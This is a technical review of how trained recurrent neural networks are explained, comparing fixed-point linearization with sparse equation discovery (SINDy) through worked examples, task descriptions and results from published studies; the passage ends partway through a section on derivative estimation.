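# Sparse equation discovery and fixed-point linearization as explanations of trained recurrent networks

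## The network, the three tasks and the two kinds of explanation

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose internal state at each moment depends on its previous state and the current input. This feedback gives the network a memory, which makes it useful for speech, text, movement and other things that unfold in time. Neuroscientists also train RNNs on tasks that laboratory animals perform, then study the trained networks for hypotheses about the brain. Training specifies what the network should output, but not how it should compute it. Sussillo and Barak (2012) observed in *Opening the Black Box* that, for this reason, people often treat a trained network as a black box, even though they can read every weight in it.

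Fixed-point linearization explains a trained recurrent network by looking for states where its activity changes little or not at all, and describing the motion around each one with a linear system. Sparse equation discovery fits one short nonlinear equation to the motion over the whole region of states that the network uses. Its best-known form is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). Both methods treat the network as a dynamical system, an approach that *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) reviews for neuroscience.

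### The equation

The activities of all $N$ units at one moment form a vector $x$, the hidden state. In continuous time a standard RNN obeys

$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + W\,r(x) + B\,u(t).$$

The function $r$ converts each unit's activity into a firing rate between −1 and 1, usually with a hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The matrix $W$ weights the rates passed between units, $B$ weights the input $u$, and the time constant $\tau$ sets how fast the activity changes. Without $W$ and $B$, every unit's activity would decay to zero. The network's output is a readout $z = Y\,r(x)$, a weighted sum of the rates. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for a network of 100 units, with a noise term on the right-hand side.

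A computer advances the state in steps. With a step of length $\Delta t$ the simplest scheme is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\bigl(-x_t + W\,r(x_t) + B\,u_t\bigr).$$

A more general form is $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $h$ is again the hidden state. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) starts from this discrete form, which also covers architectures with gates that control what the network keeps. Some networks sum their inputs before applying the nonlinearity, including the 256-unit network in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024). This changes the details of the matrices but not the concepts below.

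### Fixed points, eigenvalues and basins

State space is the space of all possible hidden states, with one axis per unit. At every point of it the equation gives a direction and a speed of change, and this assignment is the vector field. A trajectory is the path that a state follows through the field. Nobody can picture a hundred axes, so a system with two variables, which Sussillo and Barak use as an illustration, is a better place to begin:

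$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2.$$

The dot means rate of change. A fixed point is a state where both rates are zero, and this system has three of them: $(0,0)$, $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, -\tfrac12)$. To learn what happens near each one, take the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

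Linearization replaces the true dynamics near a fixed point $x^*$ with the linear system $\dot\delta \approx J(x^*)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small displacement from $x^*$. In this system, a displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ with real eigenvalue $\lambda$ keeps its direction and changes in size as $e^{\lambda t}$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the displacement grows. If $\lambda$ is negative, it shrinks to about 37% of its size in a time $1/|\lambda|$, the time constant of that direction. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation. Their real part sets the rate of growth or decay, and their imaginary part sets the frequency.

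The following worked example uses the two equations. At the origin the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. A small displacement along $(1, 0.37)$ grows by a factor of $e$ every 2.7 time units, and one along $(1, -1.37)$ shrinks by the same factor every 0.73. A fixed point with both growing and shrinking directions is a saddle. At each of the other two fixed points the only eigenvalue is −1, so all small displacements die away and the point is an attractor. The set of starting states that end at an attractor is its basin of attraction. The border between the two basins is a curve that passes through the saddle, tangent to the shrinking direction there.

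For the network itself, the Jacobian is $\frac{1}{\tau}\bigl(-I + W D\bigr)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the squashing function at each unit's current activity. The same weights therefore give different linear systems in different parts of state space. In discrete time, the simple stepping scheme turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $1 + \lambda\,\Delta t$, and a direction is stable when $|1 + \lambda\,\Delta t| < 1$. With a step of 0.1, the saddle's eigenvalues become 1.037 and 0.863.

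Each constant input defines a different dynamical system with its own fixed points. A numerical search rarely finds a speed of exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a tolerance. States that pass only a looser tolerance are called slow points. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* measures half the squared speed and sets the limit at 0.01 for a slow point and 0.0001 for a fixed point. *JEDI* (2026), a study of learned models of neural dynamics, uses a limit of $10^{-15}$ on a similar quantity for a memory task.

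When no eigenvalue has a real part of zero, the fixed point is hyperbolic, and the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the nonlinear system near it behaves qualitatively like its linearization. The theorem does not give the size of the region where this holds. It also does not apply to fixed points with a neutral direction, though Smith and Linderman's paper reports that this has not been a major problem in practice.

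### Three tasks

The n-bit flip-flop is a pure memory task. The network has $n$ input channels and $n$ outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, with brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random moments. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore pulses on the others, so a pulse that repeats the stored sign should change nothing. The three-bit version of Sussillo and Barak has $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of signs. Because the inputs are zero between pulses, the hidden state has to store the current combination until the next pulse arrives.

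Evidence integration asks for a graded memory. One noisy input $u(t)$ arrives, and the target is its running total,

$$z(t) = \int_0^t u(s)\,ds,$$

often with an upper and a lower bound at which the total stops. In the decision version only the sign at the end counts. The network has to remember a number that may lie anywhere in a range, and it has to let new evidence move that number. Ordinary decay is fatal here. Suppose the evidence lasts 750 milliseconds and the network stores the total along a direction with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. By the end, the first piece of evidence has shrunk to $e^{-7.5}$, less than a thousandth of its original weight. A good integrator needs a direction whose eigenvalue is very close to zero, which is how the idea of a line attractor enters: a curve of fixed or slow points that draws in nearby states, with each position along the curve standing for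 one stored value.

Context-dependent integration adds a choice between two input streams. The task comes from an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), described in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Two macaque monkeys viewed a field of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the prevailing motion or colour, and the monkey answered with an eye movement to one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers under the two cues.

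The network version has four inputs. Two carry the motion and colour evidence, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two carry the context, with one set to 1 and the other to 0. In the version that Marraffa and Krause's group analysed, the evidence takes average values of ±0.009, ±0.036 or ±0.15. At first only the context input is on and the target output is constant. Then the evidence begins, and the target moves to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the relevant stream. The network must keep a running total of the relevant evidence and exclude the other stream, although both feed the same units. It doesn't need to store the context cue, because the context input stays on throughout. The output of the network that Mante and Sussillo's team trained was essentially the bounded integral of the relevant input, and the irrelevant input did not affect it.

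### What an explanation adds when the weights are in plain sight

A network of 1,000 units, the size that Sussillo and Barak used for the flip-flop, has a recurrent matrix of a million entries. Anyone who has the matrix can simulate the network and get the right answer for any input, so there is little reason to expect an explanation to predict better. But without running the simulation, a person can't tell from the matrix how weak a pulse can be and still flip the bit, how long a stored total lasts, or which change to the weights would make the network respond to the wrong input stream. An explanation is useful if a person can answer such questions from something small, and if the answers are also correct for the full network.

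Fixed-point linearization offers a list. Each entry is a fixed or slow point together with its Jacobian, and for each entry one can read off which directions decay, which grow, how fast, and how a small input pushes the state. These are local explanations: each is trustworthy close to its own point. Sparse regression aims at a global explanation, a single equation

$$\dot\eta = f(\eta, u)$$

in a few latent variables $\eta$ that summarize the hidden state, with $f$ made up of a handful of terms. One equation should then cover several fixed points, the basins around them and the passage from one to another. "Global" means here the region that the network visits during the task. Neither method has much to offer about the rest of state space.

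The two-variable system illustrates how the two kinds of explanation differ. It can be described by a list of three fixed points and their matrices, or by two lines of equations. If a state starts slightly off the saddle, at $x_1 = 0.01$ along the growing direction, the linear system at the saddle puts $x_1$ at 1 after about 12.6 time units and at about 39 after ten more. In the true system, $x_1$ levels off at 1, where there is an attractor. The list includes that attractor but doesn't specify when to switch from one matrix to the next.

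In a second example, adding the term $x_1^2(1-x_1^2)^2$ to the first equation leaves all three fixed points and their Jacobians unchanged, because the term and its slope are both zero at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = \pm 1$. It also creates no new fixed point between $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$. But $x_1$ now changes 1.75 times as fast as before at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$, halfway from the saddle to the right-hand attractor, and at a quarter of its former speed at the mirror-image point on the left. The basin of the right-hand attractor also grows. A list of fixed points and Jacobians therefore cannot distinguish the two systems, though a search for slow points might find the slow stretch on the left. An accurate equation for the whole region distinguishes them, and solving for its zeros and differentiating it still gives the list.

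Switching between linear systems also causes trouble in practice. Smith and his co-authors note that the standard search returns a set of points but no rule for choosing which one applies to a given state. When they ran the linear systems forward for many steps, errors built up until the trajectory diverged, so they scored the standard method on single-step predictions, each starting from the network's true state. Marraffa and colleagues object that the threshold for a slow point is subjective, that linearization is valid near fixed points but not near slow ones, and that a region with several isolated fixed points cannot be linear. Sussillo and Barak had earlier defended linearizing near slow points, arguing that where the leftover speed is small enough, the linear term still dominates at moderate distances and the constant drift is negligible on the time scale of the task. Both views can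 be right, because the drift may be harmless during a trial and still determine where the state would eventually end up.

The global approach, SINDy, relies on the governing function having only a few active terms. *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System* (2016) notes that this is often true of systems in general, but it may not be true of a trained RNN. In a fully connected network of 100 units, the true equation for each unit contains 100 tanh terms, so a short equation can exist only in well-chosen latent variables, and even then it is usually an approximation. A fitted equation can also reproduce the trajectories it was fitted to but misplace a fixed point.

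### How much direct evidence there is

The obvious way to settle the matter would be to apply both methods to one task-trained RNN and compare their predictions. No study that does this appeared in two searches of a large preprint archive for fixed-point analysis together with SINDy or symbolic regression (a broader family of methods that search for formulas). The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a study may exist.

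The most closely related work is by Marraffa and colleagues. They replaced the dynamics of the context-dependent network, and of two others trained in earlier studies, with a polynomial in one variable, the position along a curve through a fixed point. They then compared the result with the older line-attractor account, which gives a comparison of a local and a more global description of the same network. But their method keeps every power up to a chosen degree, whereas sparse regression would discard most of them, and it needs a known fixed point to start from. Its success is therefore evidence that a short nonlinear equation can work for such a network, but only indirect evidence that SINDy would find one.

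*JEDI* makes a related comparison. It fits a learned model to the activity of an RNN trained to remember an angle, then compares the model's fixed points with those of the RNN. The comparison is qualitative, and the fitted model is not a sparse equation.

Other papers use both SINDy and RNNs, but not to explain a trained RNN. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* (2025) rewrites a SINDy equation as a recurrent unit and builds it into a larger network to identify governing physics. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) fits SINDy and RNNs separately to the same external systems and compares them as models of those systems.

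## The case for fixed points and local linear dynamics

Sussillo and Barak proposed fixed-point linearization as a hypothesis about how trained networks perform their tasks, and no theorem guarantees that it holds. Smith and colleagues concede this, but defend the method by citing the many networks for which it has led to an insight.

### Finding the points

Attractors are easy to find because a simulation with constant input usually ends at one. Running the equations backwards finds repellers, which nearby states leave in every direction. Neither method works for a saddle, because nearby states move away from it along some directions whether time runs forwards or backwards. But a saddle with only one unstable direction can draw in states from a large part of state space and send them to two different attractors, so an analysis that omits saddles may miss what determines which attractor the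 network reaches.

The search therefore replaces simulation with minimization. The analyst first freezes the input at a constant value $u^*$. Pulses and noisy evidence go to zero, since the question is what the network does without them. An input that stays on for a whole trial, such as a context cue, keeps its value, and each value needs its own search. Let $v(h)$ be the velocity of the hidden state under the frozen input: $dh/dt$ in continuous time, $F(h,u^*)-h$ in discrete time. The speed function is

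$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,|v(h)|^2.$$

The function $q$ is zero only at fixed points and small wherever the network moves slowly. An optimizer adjusts $h$, while keeping the weights fixed, until $q$ stops falling or drops below a cutoff. The gradient of $q$ is $J^{\mathsf T}v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $v$. At a small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point, $q$ is roughly $\tfrac12|J\delta|^2$, which is bowl-shaped unless $J$ has a zero eigenvalue. For the saddle at the origin of the earlier two-variable system, the curvatures are 0.12 and 2.13. Both are positive, so minimizing $q$ leads to the saddle, even though the system's own motion would move away from it.

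Because $q$ usually has many minima, the optimizer has to start from many states, and states that the network visits are the natural choice. Sussillo and Barak drew 600 from the transitions of their flip-flop network. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 from networks that classify the sentiment of text. For each of two rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used only the average activity and five copies of it with slight random changes. Starting from six states so close together may well find the point that organizes a rhythm, but it reveals little about the rest of state space.

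Early versions of the fixed-point search required researchers to work out derivatives by hand for each architecture. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that computes them automatically. It also handles gated architectures such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), and its worked example is a 16-unit LSTM trained on the flip-flop task.

Searches from different starting points often converge to the same fixed point, but rounding errors make the results differ slightly, so the analyst has to merge the duplicates. In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) count two points as one if every coordinate agrees to within $2^{-21}$, about half a millionth.

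Their report supports a different way of finding the points. Choose any nonzero vector $c$. The directional fiber of $c$ is the set of states where the velocity is parallel to $c$, which means

$$v(h) - \alpha c = 0$$

for some number $\alpha$. These are $N$ equations in $N+1$ unknowns, so the solutions normally form curves, and every fixed point lies on them, at $\alpha = 0$. The algorithm takes a step along the tangent, returns to the curve with Newton's method and looks for places where $\alpha$ passes through zero. If the weight matrix is invertible, Katz and Reggia can compute a step size for which Newton's method provably lands where a continuous walk along the curve would have arrived.

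On one network of 64 units, this traversal found 694 fixed points that a standard solver missed, but missed 476 that the solver found. The traversal can miss points because a fiber can consist of several separate curves, and it follows only one of them.

*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives a method for finding every fixed point in one special class of networks, those with piecewise-linear units and a low-rank recurrent matrix. Low rank means that the recurrent input to the units varies along only a few directions. The state of such a network can reach only some of the regions where the dynamics are linear, and the method solves for the fixed points region by region. It found all 17 fixed points of an example network, while an approximate algorithm with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some. However, the exact method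 may require too much computation even at moderate rank.

When a search finds a fixed point, anyone can verify it by substituting it into the network's equation, but it is hard to show that the network has no others.

### What the Jacobian provides

At each point the analyst computes the Jacobian and splits it into modes,

$$J = \sum_a \lambda_a\, r_a\, l_a^{\mathsf T}.$$

The right eigenvectors $r_a$ are the growing and shrinking directions of the earlier examples. The left eigenvector $l_a$ determines how much of an input enters that mode. If a brief input displaces the state by $b$, then in the linear system

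$$\delta(t) = \sum_a e^{\lambda_a t}\,(l_a\cdot b)\,r_a .$$

In discrete time, the linearization uses the Jacobian of the update $F$. Mode $a$ is multiplied by $\lambda_a^t$ after $t$ steps, instead of by $e^{\lambda_a t}$, so a mode that stays constant has an eigenvalue of 1 instead of 0.

In a trained network the right eigenvectors are rarely perpendicular to one another, so the left eigenvectors usually point in different directions from the matching right ones. For example, the growing direction of the two-variable saddle is $r = (1, 0.37)$, and the matching left eigenvector, scaled so that $l\cdot r = 1$, is $(0.79, 0.58)$. For a displacement of one unit along the second axis, perpendicular projection onto the growing direction gives a length of 0.34, but the part that grows has a length of 0.61. In context-dependent decisions, the selection vector is a left eigenvector of this kind.

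The Jacobian is attractive as an explanation because it is computed from the true weights by differentiation, without regression or a list of candidate terms. It therefore covers directions in which the recorded trajectories never moved, where an equation fitted to those trajectories would have to extrapolate.

The eigenvalues at a fixed point also don't depend on the coordinates. Under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates with derivative $M$ at the fixed point, the Jacobian becomes $MJM^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. A time constant of 500 milliseconds is therefore a property of the network. The number of terms in an equation does depend on the coordinates, since an equation that is short in one set can be long in another.

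The advantage weakens at slow points, where a nonlinear change of coordinates adds a term to the Jacobian proportional to the remaining velocity, so the eigenvalues shift a little. The function $q$ also depends on the coordinates, so rescaling a single unit changes which states count as slow.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves. It is a good test of fixed-point linearization because its trajectories circle far from any fixed point. A constant input set the frequency to one of 51 values. With that input included in the search, they found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Each fixed point had two unstable directions, with a complex pair of eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. The search did not use the target frequency, so the match is evidence for the method. But the linear system can't explain the wave's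 amplitude, because its oscillations grow without limit. The nonlinear terms are needed to keep the network's output at an amplitude of 1.

### Where the linear system can be trusted

The full expansion of the velocity around a candidate point $h^*$ is

$$v(h^*+\delta) = v(h^*) + J\delta + \tfrac12 v''[\delta,\delta] + \dots$$

The last term shown is quadratic in the displacement. Sussillo and Barak trust the linear term where it outweighs both its neighbours:

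$$|J\delta| > |v(h^*)| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |J\delta| > \bigl|\tfrac12 v''[\delta,\delta]\bigr|.$$

The linear description holds only when the displacement from $h^*$ is small enough for the linear term to outweigh the quadratic term and large enough for it to outweigh the constant term $v(h^*)$. At a true fixed point the constant term is zero, so there is no lower limit. Around a slow point, the description holds at best at intermediate distances. An analyst can check these conditions directly because the weights are available. In the sine-wave network, the linear term was at least twice the quadratic term on all 51 trajectories.

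The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports only some of what analysts read from a Jacobian. It matches the nonlinear trajectories near a hyperbolic fixed point to the linear ones by a continuous deformation, which preserves which directions grow and which shrink, but not how fast. Such a deformation can match any two linear systems of the same dimension in which everything decays, even if one has a time constant of a millisecond and the other of an hour. The expansion and its two inequalities, not the theorem, justify the numerical rates.

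The theorem also does not apply when a direction is neutral. The systems $\dot y = -y^3$ and $\dot y = y^3$ both have a fixed point at zero with eigenvalue 0, and both linearize to $\dot y = 0$, so linearization predicts that a state at $y = 0.1$ stays there. In fact, the state falls to 0.058 after 100 time units in the first system and diverges to infinity at time 50 in the second. After ten time units, though, the values are 0.091 and 0.112, which may be close enough for a short trial. Both integration tasks depend on points of nearly this kind. Smith and colleagues defend the method by citing its practical record, which is some reassurance, but that record consists of tasks that end after a limited time.

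At a slow point one must also decide what to do with the constant term. Write $c_a = l_a\cdot v(h^*)$ for its share in mode $a$. The solution of the linear system is

$$\delta_a(t) = e^{\lambda_a t}\,\delta_a(0) + \frac{c_a}{\lambda_a}\bigl(e^{\lambda_a t}-1\bigr).$$

In a decaying mode, the constant only shifts the resting point by $c_a/|\lambda_a|$. In a neutral mode, the second term becomes $c_a t$, a steady drift. An analyst may drop the constant in these modes if the shift, or the drift over a whole trial, is small compared with the displacements the task uses. In a growing mode, dropping it requires an initial displacement much larger than $|c_a|/\lambda_a$. Sussillo and Barak kept the constant in their equations, although they thought it negligible.

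They illustrate the problem with another two-variable system,

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - \bigl(x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a\bigr), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2 .$$

For a small positive $a$, the system has no fixed point, but $q$ still has a minimum at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac a2)$, a "ghost" that slows trajectories and funnels them into one path. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper prints −√2 for the second, which doesn't fit its own matrix). The constant term, $-\tfrac a2(1,1)$, lies exactly along the neutral direction. With $a = 0.01$, a state that starts at the ghost moves by about 0.05 on each axis in ten time units and has left the neighbourhood by time 30. The ghost therefore works as well as a fixed point for a ten-unit trial, but not as a long-term memory.

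The drift $v$ at a ghost must partly align with the neutral mode. A ghost is a minimum where $q$ is above zero, so the gradient $J^{\mathsf T}v$ is zero although $v$ is not. This makes $v$ a left eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue zero, so it always has a component in the neutral mode, along which the linear dynamics do not correct the drift.

All this depends on a cutoff for $q$ that the analyst picks by hand. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) both use $10^{-8}$, while the rhythm-switching study uses $10^{-10}$. These cutoffs are hard to compare because some papers leave out the factor of one half in $q$, and because $q$ depends on the step size in discrete time. There, $v$ is the change per step, so a step one tenth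 as long as the time constant makes $q$ a hundred times smaller for the same motion.

Converting the cutoff into a distance is more informative. The speed is $\sqrt{2q}$, so a state at $q = 10^{-4}$ could drift by as much as 0.4 in 30 time units, and one at $10^{-10}$ by only 0.0004. An analyst who can accept a drift of $\varepsilon$ over a trial of length $T$ should therefore set the cutoff near $\tfrac12(\varepsilon/T)^2$. Repeating the analysis with other cutoffs is a further check, and it gave similar results in the sentiment study.

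A stricter cutoff isn't always better. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that training on trials of finite length doesn't require a network to develop exact fixed points. When the study let navigation networks relax towards their attractors, the accuracy of decoding position eventually fell, a sign that the networks had moved on to fixed points irrelevant to the task. Katz and Reggia avoid the hand-picked cutoff by accepting a point only if its remaining velocity is within a bound on rounding error. This criterion is sound for true fixed points, but it excludes the slow points that many trained networks appear to rely on.

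### Thousands of networks

An analysis of a single network may describe an accident of its training. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examined how much of the fixed-point description carries over from one network to another. The study combined four architectures (the plain RNN, the GRU, the LSTM and a simpler gated network, the UGRNN) with two activation functions (tanh and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of weight penalty. With 30 random seeds for each of the 96 configurations, there were 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, the sine-wave generator and context-dependent integration.

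They compared the networks' geometry using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which reduces each network's responses to the principal components that hold about 95% of the variance, finds the linear transformation that makes two networks' responses correlate best, and averages the correlations. To compare topology in the flip-flop task, they built a graph whose nodes are the fixed points. They started each network 100 times from slightly beside each point, recorded where it ended up, and used the frequencies as the edge weights.

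Geometry differed systematically with architecture and activation function in all three tasks. It could even correlate better between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions, so it was a poor guide to whether a network had learned anything. The fixed-point graphs of the flip-flop networks, by contrast, were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, the networks had a single fixed point for each target frequency, with an oscillating mode near that frequency.

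The integration task fits the pattern less well. Its graphs joined neighbouring points along an approximate line attractor, and they grouped by activation function but not strongly by architecture. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also report that, in the linear systems, the plain RNN integrated its input with one mode of eigenvalue 1, whereas the gated networks spread the same computation over many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

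This is the best evidence that fixed points capture something the task imposes, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards topology. A graph leaves out shapes and speeds, so graphs can differ in fewer ways than full sets of responses, and with one fixed point per input they can hardly differ at all. The method also requires networks to have equal numbers of fixed points, which the team describes as the major limitation of the analysis. They discarded networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the population but were the ones whose topology certainly differed. Even so, more than 90% of the networks had the same number of fixed points, although the training objective didn't require this.

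The result also weakens the case for sparse equation discovery. SVCCA ignores differences that a linear change of axes could remove, so no such change would eliminate the differences it measured between architectures. An equation fitted in a network's principal components would probably vary with architecture in the same way.

### Which point to expand around

Simulating a network with a set of linear systems requires a rule for choosing among them. At every time step, Sussillo and Barak used the linear system of the nearest slow point, including its constant term. They tested this rule on a network of 100 units that outputs the average of the last two input pulses. The network has to store two numbers, and it does so on a two-dimensional surface of slow points. Sussillo and Barak collected 2,000 of these points with $q$ just below $10^{-10}$, a compromise between accurate linear systems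 and full coverage of the surface.

They let the full network process each pulse, then ran both systems for 20 seconds. The mean squared difference between the two was 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the value that had to move into the older slot. The second error corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.27, which is considerable when pulses range from −1 to 1.

Smith and colleagues answered the problem by making the choice of point part of the training. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS) has its own state $a_t$ and a second network $E$, the expansion network, which maps the current state to an expansion point:

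$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}),$$
$$a_t = e_t + \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(e_t,u^*)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(e_t,u^*)\,(u_t-u^*).$$

Both matrices are derivatives of the RNN's update, so the linear systems share its weights, and each expansion point can have its own linear system. The equation has no constant term, which is valid only if $e_t$ is close to a fixed point.

Training enforces this through a loss with four parts,

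$$\mathcal L = \lambda_R\mathcal L_{\rm RNN} + \lambda_J\mathcal L_{\rm JSLDS} + \lambda_e\sum_t|e_t-F(e_t,u^*)|^2 + \lambda_a\sum_t|a_t-h_t|^2 .$$

$\mathcal L_{\rm RNN}$ and $\mathcal L_{\rm JSLDS}$ are the two systems' errors on the task. The sum weighted by $\lambda_e$ is twice the speed function at the expansion points, and the one weighted by $\lambda_a$ keeps the two systems' states close to each other. Both synthetic tasks use $\lambda_e = 100$ and $\lambda_a = 10$, with task weights between 1 and 3. The optimizer adjusts the RNN and the expansion network at the same time.

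They tested the method on the three-bit flip-flop with a 100-unit GRU and on context-dependent integration with a 128-unit plain RNN. Trials lasted 25 steps. They measured error as the distance between the approximate state and the RNN's true state, divided by the norm of the true state. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Task | Nearest fixed or slow point, one step ahead | JSLDS, whole trial |
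|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

Even on the easier one-step test, the standard method had errors of 29% and 39%. These errors are large for a method whose appeal is that it uses the true weights. They suggest linear systems that are correct near each fixed point can still model the trajectories between those points badly.

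The columns describe different networks, however. The standard method was applied to normally trained RNNs, and the JSLDS to RNNs co-trained with it. In the flip-flop task, normal training gave stable fixed points at the eight memory states, with saddles between them. Co-training gave eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and a looser cutoff revealed more such points where the saddles would have been. Co-training had the same effect when it started from the weights of a normally trained network. The low error was therefore measured on a network that co-training had made easier to linearize, and it does not show that the JSLDS explains the normally trained one.

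It also limits the universality result, because changing the training objective can change the fixed-point structure for the same task. The new points are close to non-hyperbolic, so the method's error is low where the Hartman–Grobman theorem offers the least support, a limitation that Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

In the integration task, normal training and co-training led to essentially the same solution, with a leading eigenvalue of 1 in both contexts, although the normally trained network's other eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts. The drop from 0.385 to 0.0091 is therefore better evidence here that the nearest-point rule was at fault, and that a good rule for switching between linear systems can reproduce whole trials.

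Smith and colleagues also built the JSLDS into a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a reaching monkey. The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system was enough and the choice of expansion point did not matter.

They expect the method to fail only where switching between linear systems around fixed points describes the dynamics badly, so they suggest using it to probe the limits of fixed-point explanations. A failure could reveal such a limit, but it could also result from a poorly trained expansion network. A success is also ambiguous, as the flip-flop shows, unless the analyst checks that co-training did not change the network's fixed points.

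## The case for one sparse equation

A single nonlinear equation needs no rule for switching between linear systems, because its nonlinear terms change the local linear behaviour as the state moves. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced SINDy in *Discovering governing equations from data* to find such an equation from measurements. They compare its purpose to Newton's advance on Kepler. Newton's law covers both the elliptical orbits Kepler described and what a planet does after something disturbs it.

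### The regression

The analyst records $n$ variables at $m$ moments and stacks the records as the rows of a matrix $X$. A second matrix $\dot X$, of the same shape, holds the rates of change at the same moments. The library is the list of candidate functions that may appear in the equation. Evaluating every candidate at every recorded state gives a third matrix, for example

$$\Theta(X) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_1 & x_2 & x_1^2 & x_1x_2 & x_2^2 & \cdots \end{pmatrix},$$

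where each entry stands for a column of $m$ numbers. The task is then to find coefficients $\Xi$ with

$$\dot X \approx \Theta(X)\,\Xi .$$

Each column of $\Xi$ belongs to one variable, and its nonzero entries are the terms of that variable's equation.

Ordinary least squares would give almost every candidate a nonzero coefficient. Sequentially thresholded least squares fits all the candidates, sets every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero, refits the remaining candidates, and repeats until no more are removed. The code that Brunton and colleagues published runs ten rounds. They mention the LASSO, a regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients, as an alternative that can be slow on very large data sets.

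A worked example shows the procedure. Take a network with a single unit that excites itself, $\dot x = -x + 2\tanh x$. It has an unstable fixed point at 0 and attractors at about ±1.92. Evaluate the velocity at the ten states ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±2.5, and let the library contain $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Least squares gives

$$\dot x \approx 0.537\,x - 0.125\,x^3 ,$$

with zeros for the even terms because the samples are symmetric. A threshold of 0.1 keeps both remaining terms. A threshold of 0.2 deletes the cubic term. The next fit puts the linear coefficient at −0.019, so the algorithm deletes that as well and returns no equation at all. But if the analyst measures activity in units twice as large, with $y = x/2$, the same fit reads $\dot y \approx 0.537\,y - 0.499\,y^3$, and the threshold of 0.2 keeps both terms. A threshold therefore means nothing until the analyst has fixed the scale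 of the variables.

Brunton and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by trying many values and testing each resulting equation on data not used in the fit. The error usually falls steeply as the first terms are added, then levels off. They choose the equation at the point where the error levels off, because further terms improve accuracy only slightly.

Their best-known test uses the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three variables and seven terms. The library held all 56 monomials up to fifth order, which gave the algorithm 168 possible coefficients. It found the right seven terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. As they added more noise, the algorithm began to pick the wrong terms before its coefficients became very inaccurate, so a threshold that works well on clean data can fail abruptly.

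Inputs enter the library as extra variables, so the library can include products of state and input. These are needed if a pulse affects the RNN differently in different states. The context-dependent task has four inputs, so with two latent variables the library has 84 monomials up to third order. Not all of them are usable, because the two context inputs always add up to 1. Their columns therefore sum to the constant column, and the regression cannot determine how to divide a coefficient among the three. The analyst has to drop one of them or feed the network combinations of inputs that never occur in the task.

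### Exact velocities and free sampling

In most applications the rates of change are the weak point, because the analyst has to estimate them from measured states. *PySINDy* (de Silva, Champion and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a sine wave measured with noise of standard deviation 0.01. If the samples are 0.01 time units apart, a central difference turns that noise into an error with standard deviation 0.71, while the true derivative never exceeds 1. Brunton and colleagues smooth the derivative to reduce such errors.

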